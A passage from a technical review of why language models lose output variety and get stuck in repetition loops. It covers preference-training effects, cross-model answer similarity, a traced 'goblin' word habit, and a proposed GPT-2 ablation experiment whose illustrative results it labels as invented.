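where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its probability under the base model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, the best possible trained model has

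$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a base model generates three jokes about coffee, which raters find equally funny, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 6. Raising the probabilities to the sixth power and rescaling them gives 0.95, 0.04 and 0.004, so the trained model gives nearly everyone the same joke. This is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/6, but for whole answers instead of single tokens.

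Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the preference using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the answer with the more probable wording more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another's.

But equally correct answers may differ in quality. Clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case part of $\alpha$ reflects quality. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so they don't show how large $\gamma$ would be in a real model.

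Other work does suggest that preference training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which training on example answers preserved variety but direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples could make answers too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports less varied grammar and vocabulary in newer instruction-tuned models than in older models without such tuning, but models from different generations also differ in many other ways.

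### Getting the variety back

If the original answers are still in the model, a different prompt might bring them out. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, each with its probability. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. Models asked to name a US state kept giving California and Texas, but when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for several states with probabilities, its probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

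*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model for all the answers worked about as well as asking for probabilities, and sometimes better, so the probabilities may not be the important part. In either case, the result shows that preference training left much of the variety intact, but not that raters' taste for familiar text caused the narrowing.

### How alike different models' answers are

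Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared models' answers to 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers turned each answer into a vector representing its meaning and measured how similar the vectors were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8.

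Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos when asked for one about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a phone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data, or training on other models' output, may explain the similarity.

These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how alike good answers to the same request should be. Random pairs of answers had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests, and two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a motto. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the reported effect comes from the answers responding to the same request, although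 some similarity remained under a stricter comparison.

They also dispute the best-known example, in which 25 models' metaphors about time seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and the other about weavers. Their own analysis of the answers did not support this grouping. They leave open whether models are unusually alike.

### Where the goblins came from

A company that trains a model can sometimes trace a habit to a particular reward, as OpenAI did in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" became 52% more common. References to these creatures increased again with GPT-5.4.

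ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including a playful one called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. The part of the Nerdy instructions that OpenAI published includes a request for playful language but no mention of goblins.

OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher. Although this reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, mentions of creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions.

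Reusing a model's answers as training examples could then have strengthened the habit. Many of GPT-5.5's training examples contained "goblin" or "gremlin", and the investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. It mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool banning such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

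This evidence is unusually direct because the company could inspect the rewards and track the word through training. But it comes from the company's own account, which doesn't describe retraining the same model without the reward. That comparison would show how much of the increase the reward caused.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno linked one open model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

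### From common words to rare phrases

GPT-2's greedy text used too many common words. In their preprint *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) report that frontier models now show the opposite bias. They collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models. All nine frontier and near-frontier models used rare word sequences more often than human writers did. These models also more often gave inanimate subjects verbs that normally need a living subject, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail."

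A model can overuse a rare phrase made up of common words. In one coding conversation, Claude Opus 5 used a word pair four times, though that pair never occurred in the human reference text.

Some of the difference could come from the choice of human text. The human text compared with chat was film subtitles, and people in films rarely discuss what users ask chatbots about. Clark and colleagues therefore also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which changed the wording but roughly kept the meaning. Rare word sequences then appeared less often in the frontier models' text. Translation tends to replace unusual wording in any text, but the change was small or absent for the Llama models and the base version of Olmo, an open model family.

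In the Olmo models, the effect grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the reasoning model, which suggests that post-training caused it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons on features that make text hard to read, so making models more capable doesn't inevitably produce the effect.

*Not X, but When* (2026) found that, in Mandarin, five models used a "not X but Y" construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did, although the people answered different prompts.

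Clark and colleagues suggest that the rare phrases come from training that rewards correct mathematics or working code, whether or not the text is easy to read. Because this differs from training on raters' preferences, the phrases need not contradict the claim that raters push models towards familiar wording. If the training that rewards correctness also favours short answers, a model may learn to pack more information into fewer words.

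Clark and colleagues tested part of this by training a small Qwen model to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for length. Each sentence could be written in a longer or shorter form, for example with or without an optional "that". When nothing held the model close to its original probabilities, every length penalty they tried made it choose the shorter form almost every time. It also began dropping "that" in constructions it had not been trained on, but the preference for brevity spread to only one of four unrelated kinds of construction. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar. It didn't test whether a length penalty produces rare word pairs or inanimate subjects with lively verbs, and the researchers could not observe how the frontier models were trained.

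## How to tell the explanations apart

Many different remedies reduce looping, so the success of any one is weak evidence about the cause. A better test changes one factor and measures an effect that the explanations predict differently.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause. "Fewer" means fewer loops or a lower probability that a loop continues, and "more" means the opposite. A dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

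| Change | Decoding rule | Self-reinforcement | Copying heads and neurons | Training text | Objective | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling instead of greedy decoding | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| More copies in the context | – | More | More | More | – | Same |
| Removing a copying head or neuron during a loop | – | – | Fewer | – | – | Other errors |
| Less repetition in the training text | – | – | Fewer | Fewer | Same | Fewer |
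| Penalising repeats in training | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| A harder task | More | – | – | – | – | More |

All six explanations predict that sampling and a training penalty will reduce repetition, so seeing that result can't tell them apart. Sampling picks the top token less often, so it weakens a loop regardless of why the loop token ranked first. Loops that remain when a model samples from all tokens at temperature 1 are more informative, because the decoding rule can't explain them.

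The entry for uncertainty and training text follows from Pipis and colleagues' calculation. If the training text returned to earlier steps 10% of the time instead of 30%, it would take ten indistinguishable forward steps, rather than three, for going back to become the most likely choice.

Many of the dashes appear because the explanations answer different questions. Uncertainty is mainly about how a loop starts. Self-reinforcement and copying heads are about why it continues, and the training text and the objective are about where the tendency came from. The decoding rule affects both the start and the continuation. More than one explanation can therefore be true of the same loop. For example, a model listing constellations might run out of names, repeat the last one, and keep repeating it because of copying heads that developed from repeated word pairs in its training text.

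Explanations compete only when they answer the same question, such as how loops start. The decoding and uncertainty explanations both predict more loops on harder tasks, but the decoding explanation requires many acceptable continuations, while the uncertainty explanation requires a model that doesn't know the right one. Asking for an obscure fact with a single correct answer would separate them, because it meets only the second condition. Comparing a student model with its teacher also separates them, because the student looped far more on the same problems under the same decoding rule.

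Hyperfitting reduced repetition without changing the loss function, which counts against the training objective as a complete explanation of where the tendency to repeat came from. Repetition dropout is harder to interpret because it probably weakens the model's ability to copy as well as hiding repeated words.

Copying heads are a proposed mechanism for self-reinforcement, so the two explanations are compatible. The alternative to self-reinforcement is that the model makes the same choice each time with the same probabilities, as in the star-shaped graph. To distinguish them, one can measure the probability of another repeat after each copy, which rises if repetition is self-reinforcing and otherwise stays flat.

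### The same loop from two kinds of prompt

The same model can produce identical-looking loops through different processes. Mahaut and Franzon tested this by producing the same repeated text in two ways. They gave Pythia-1.4B about 16,000 passages of ordinary text and had it continue each one by greedy decoding. 82.5% of the continuations became repetitive, typically with a repeating unit of about 25 tokens. They also gave the model prompts that already contained the repetition, and all of these led to loops.

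In one example, a natural prompt about downloading a *Justice League* film led the model to repeat "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download". A prompt consisting of that phrase produced exactly the same output. With top-p sampling at p = 0.2, the natural prompt produced a loop about the *Justice League* film instead, and at p = 0.6 it produced a sentence about superhero films. The second prompt kept producing the "Mortal Kombat" loop even at p = 1, where the model samples from all tokens.

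The wider results were less clear. When the context held only a few copies and p was below 0.5, nearly all outputs in both conditions still repeated something, but the repeated text often differed from the greedy version. When the context held more copies, the model kept reproducing the same text at high p if the repetition was prompted, while natural loops varied more. An output counted as repetitive if it contained even one repetition, so the high rates don't show that the loops lasted.

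The model's confidence also differed. It was high from the early cycles of natural loops, but in prompted loops it started low and rose sharply around the second cycle. The set-up probably explains some of this difference. Greedy decoding chose every token of the natural loop because it was the most probable, but the researchers supplied the first copy in the prompted loop, so the model did not necessarily assign it a high probability.

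Mahaut and Franzon also compared the attention heads in prompted and natural loops. In prompted loops, a few heads were strongly active, and other heads that pushed against repetition became increasingly active. In natural loops, many heads each contributed something. The two kinds of loop became more alike in later cycles, perhaps because both contexts were by then full of a repeated phrase.

This contrast depended on model size. Pythia-70M relied on the same two heads in both conditions. The results for Pythia-6.9B resembled those for Pythia-1.4B, but the researchers ran the larger model at reduced numerical precision and regard its head measurements as less reliable. They also report that small models repeat themselves more, but this trend depends on the smallest model. It became repetitive on 98.9% of 1,000 natural prompts, while the rate for Pythia-6.9B was 83.1%, almost the same as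 for Pythia-1.4B.

In the second version of their paper, Mahaut and Franzon track both kinds of repetition through training. The attention heads behind prompted repetition specialised gradually, while natural repetition appeared early and never had a clearly defined circuit. During natural loops, the model attended disproportionately to tokens that carry little information. They suggest that the model falls back on repetition when it can't retrieve anything relevant from the context.

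If loops occur before the copying heads have formed, those heads can't be necessary for all loops. But a model early in training also strongly favours frequent tokens, and a loop of commas may have little in common with a finished model's repeated paragraph. A stronger test would remove the copying heads from a finished model, both when it is asked to repeat a word and when it loops unprompted. If that stopped only the requested loops, we would learn little from experiments that ask for repetition about the loops that users complain of.

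### Models trained on the same text

If repetition in the training text fully determined a model's tendency to loop, models of similar size trained on the same text should behave alike. In a September 2026 preprint, Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models using a measure that involves no ordinary text generation. Seven of them were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and these form two groups of similarly sized models.

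The measure is a two-token map. It starts with two random tokens, finds the model's most probable next token, drops the older of the two and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \; p(x \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The model's input is therefore never longer than two tokens. If the most probable token after two newlines is another newline, the model keeps producing newlines forever, and the newline is called a fixed point. The sequence moves on if the most probable token is instead "The", though it may return to the newline later. Vera Zúñiga ran the map from 96 random starts per model and recorded the fraction, $\phi$, that ended on a fixed point. The table also gives the share of starts that ended at the most common endpoint, whether or not the sequence stayed there.

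| Model | Fraction ending on a fixed point ($\phi$) | Share at commonest endpoint | Commonest endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.432 | 0.432 | newline |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.052 | 0.464 | "side" |
| Pythia-70M | 0.802 | 0.792 | newline |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.000 | 0.536 | newline |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.036 | 0.594 | newline |

Vera Zúñiga had planned to withdraw the main claim if Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M, which are close in size, behaved alike. But about 41 of 96 starts ended on a fixed point in Pythia, compared with 5 in GPT-Neo. The difference persisted across the sizes tested in each family.

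The larger GPT-Neo models reached the newline more often than Pythia-160M did, but they didn't keep repeating it. The two model families often reach the same token but differ in whether they then repeat it. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token a model reaches and that something else determines whether the model keeps repeating it.

The cause of the difference between the families remains unknown. The split isn't between transformers and other architectures, because GPT-Neo is a transformer too. The families also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and the order of their training data, any of which could matter. The result does not contradict Li and colleagues' experiments, because more repetitive text could make every model loop more, even if models trained on the same text loop to different degrees.

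Models can behave this differently even though they learn similarly in other respects, because a small change in probability can change which token ranks first after two newlines and hardly affect predictions elsewhere. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found this similarity in more than 1,400 checkpoints of three architectures. Word frequency, short word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' word-level behaviour.

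Vera Zúñiga also compared Pythia-410M with a version trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile. The fraction was 0.458 for the original and 0.427 for the deduplicated version, a difference of 3 starts in 96. This null result is weak, partly because a comparison with so few starts could easily miss a true difference of 0.1. The deduplicated copy is also smaller, so the model went through it about one and a half times, which brought back some of the repetition that deduplication had removed. Chudnovsky and colleagues also found that repeated data does most harm at an intermediate number of repeats, so removing duplicates need not have a large effect at every level of repetition.

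The larger problem, which the preprint acknowledges, is that the map has little to do with ordinary use. The comparison includes no generated text, and nobody has shown that a model with a high $\phi$ loops more when it generates text. When the map used the last 16 tokens instead of two, $\phi$ fell to zero in four of six models. Putting nine tokens of prompt before the random start moved $\phi$ across most of its range. The result is evidence about how models process very short fragments, and a test of real loops needs realistic prompts.

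### What a good test has to control

An experiment that removes six attention heads should also, for comparison, remove many random sets of six from the same layers. One random set is not enough, because the effects of removing random heads vary a lot. If removing the chosen set reduces looping more than removing each of 20 random sets, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 21.

Researchers should choose model components using one set of prompts and count loops on another. The second set needs new topics as well as new wording, since neuron rankings hardly agreed even between loops from a single Gemma 4 prompt. Ten outputs from one prompt carry less information than one output from each of ten prompts, so the prompt should be the unit of analysis.

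Two models trained the same way from different random seeds may place the same function in different heads. A finding about the strongest copying heads in each of five models is therefore more likely to hold for a sixth than a finding about head 5 in layer 6 of one model.

The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. Common tokens usually have high inflow, so comparing endpoints with all tokens can seem to support the theory that words with high inflow cause loops. In Vera Zúñiga's data, the most common endpoint ranked in the top tenth of all tokens for inflow in 12 of 13 models, but it stood out from the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency in only 1 of the 13.

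People who don't know which outputs came from the altered model should check the loop detector's results. An edit can turn exact loops into loops with changing numbers, and a strict detector would miss these, making the edit look successful. Researchers should also record whether each output ended naturally and whether it was any good, because an edit can also stop loops by making the model write nonsense.

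Finally, a test should include natural loops as well as induced ones. Induced loops are easier to control, but Mahaut and Franzon's results give good reason to doubt that the two kinds always work the same way.

### A proposed experiment on GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small is convenient for such a test because it has only 144 attention heads, it loops readily, and researchers have already identified heads in it that copy and heads that suppress copying. The experiment described here is a proposal, and its example results are invented.

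The first step is to find the copying heads by their attention on repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages this kind of score over 1,000 sequences, which makes the ranking less dependent on one sample. Suppressing heads can attend to the same places, so the copying group should include only heads that also raise the logit of the token they attend to, with suppressing heads in a separate group. To remove a head, the researchers would replace its output with its average output over ordinary text, because later layers may never normally receive an output of zero.

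The second step crosses head removal with the number of copies. The researchers would collect several hundred phrases from GPT-2's own loops and as many ordinary sentences of the same length. They would place 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 copies of each phrase after unrelated text, and adjust the amount of that text to keep the total length constant. Otherwise, a context with more copies would also be longer. They would then measure the probability $q_n$ of the token that continues the repetition after $n$ copies, with and without the heads, and convert it to log-odds:

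$$\ell(n) = \ln\frac{q_n}{1-q_n}, \qquad D(n) = \ell_{\text{intact}}(n) - \ell_{\text{removed}}(n)$$

Suppose the log-odds in the intact model rise from 1 after one copy to 5 after sixteen (a rise in probability from 0.73 to 0.993). If removing the heads changes these log-odds to 0 and 1, $D$ grows from 1 to 4, so most of the self-reinforcement depended on the heads. If removing them changes the log-odds to 0 and 4, $D$ is 1 at both points. The heads would then help the model copy, but something else would cause the rise.

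Comparing probabilities directly would be misleading. In the second case, removing the heads lowers the probability by 0.23 after one copy but by only 0.011 after sixteen, so the heads would seem to matter less with more copies, even though their effect on the log-odds stays the same.

In the third step, the model writes freely from about 1,000 new prompts, once with greedy decoding and once sampling from all tokens. The researchers would remove the heads either starting at the first generated token or only after a loop has begun, which they could identify using Hiraoka and Inui's definition. Removing the heads from the start tests whether fewer loops begin, and removing them later tests whether existing loops end sooner.

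Testing both timings in one model might also resolve the conflict between Doan and colleagues' induction-head results and those of the forum experiment. Researchers making this comparison should report complete loops separately from the share of tokens that recur within 20 positions.

The fourth step measures frequency bias on text written by people, so that loops can't affect the result. The researchers would compare each word's average predicted probability with its actual frequency, once in passages where it has already appeared and once in passages where it hasn't. Suppose "water" is the next word at 2 in 10,000 positions before its first appearance and at 100 in 10,000 afterwards. A model that predicts 2 and 150 gives too much probability to words already in its context. A model that predicts 3 and 150 overestimates the word by half in both cases, as a bias towards common words would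 lead it to do. This comparison won't work for words such as "the", which appear in almost every passage, so the researchers would have to use very short contexts for them.

All four steps should then be repeated on other versions of GPT-2 Small trained from different seeds, with the copying heads chosen separately for each one. Stanford researchers have released several of these models.

### Which results would count against which explanation

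The table lists the most informative outcomes. "Removal" means removing the copying heads. Except where noted in the table, each outcome should hold across seeds and differ clearly from the results for random heads.

| Outcome | Counts against |
|---|---|
| Removal lowers the log-odds by the same amount at every number of copies | Copying heads as the source of self-reinforcement |
| Removal reduces loops no more than removing random heads | The chosen heads as a special cause of loops |
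| Removal stops induced loops but not natural ones | A single mechanism for all loops |
| Removal ends existing loops, but just as many loops start | Copying heads as an explanation of loop entry |
| The log-odds stay flat as copies build up in the model's own loops | Self-reinforcement as the reason those loops last |
| Sampling from all tokens still gives more loops than human text | The decoding rule as the only cause |
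| Words are over-predicted only after they have appeared | Frequency bias as the cause of overuse |

If removing a component has no effect, the component may still matter, because later components may compensate for its loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from several families of models and found that later components partly made up for the loss. The compensation varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. To prevent it, researchers could hold the later heads and neurons at their values from the intact run and measure how much the log-odds fall.

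An increase in looping after removing the heads would also be ambiguous, because the heads might have been preventing loops or the model might be using its context less. Frequency bias could help distinguish these possibilities. If removing the heads makes the model over-predict common words on human text, and looping increases most in the versions of GPT-2 where this happens, reduced use of context is the better explanation.

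The experiment can't separate the effects of the training text and the objective, because every version of GPT-2 Small in it would have learned from similar text with the same loss. Separating them requires training new models. A small study could combine two kinds of text (with many or few repeated word pairs) with two objectives (ordinary likelihood, or likelihood with a penalty on repeats). Five seeds for each combination would require 20 models. If less repetitive text reduced looping only in models that also developed weaker copying heads, this would suggest that the text affects looping through those heads.

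Part of this test may be possible without new training. Şahin and colleagues trained their model without the copying signal on the same data and settings as an ordinary model. Researchers could have both models continue the same prompts by greedy decoding and count the complete loops, which would show whether a model that is poor at copying can still get stuck in a loop.

Testing the effect of difficulty also requires a different model, since GPT-2 Small can't solve mathematics problems. A reasoning model with a stronger teacher would be more suitable, tested on easy and hard problems whose solutions are similar in length. If looping still increased with difficulty, longer answers couldn't be the reason.
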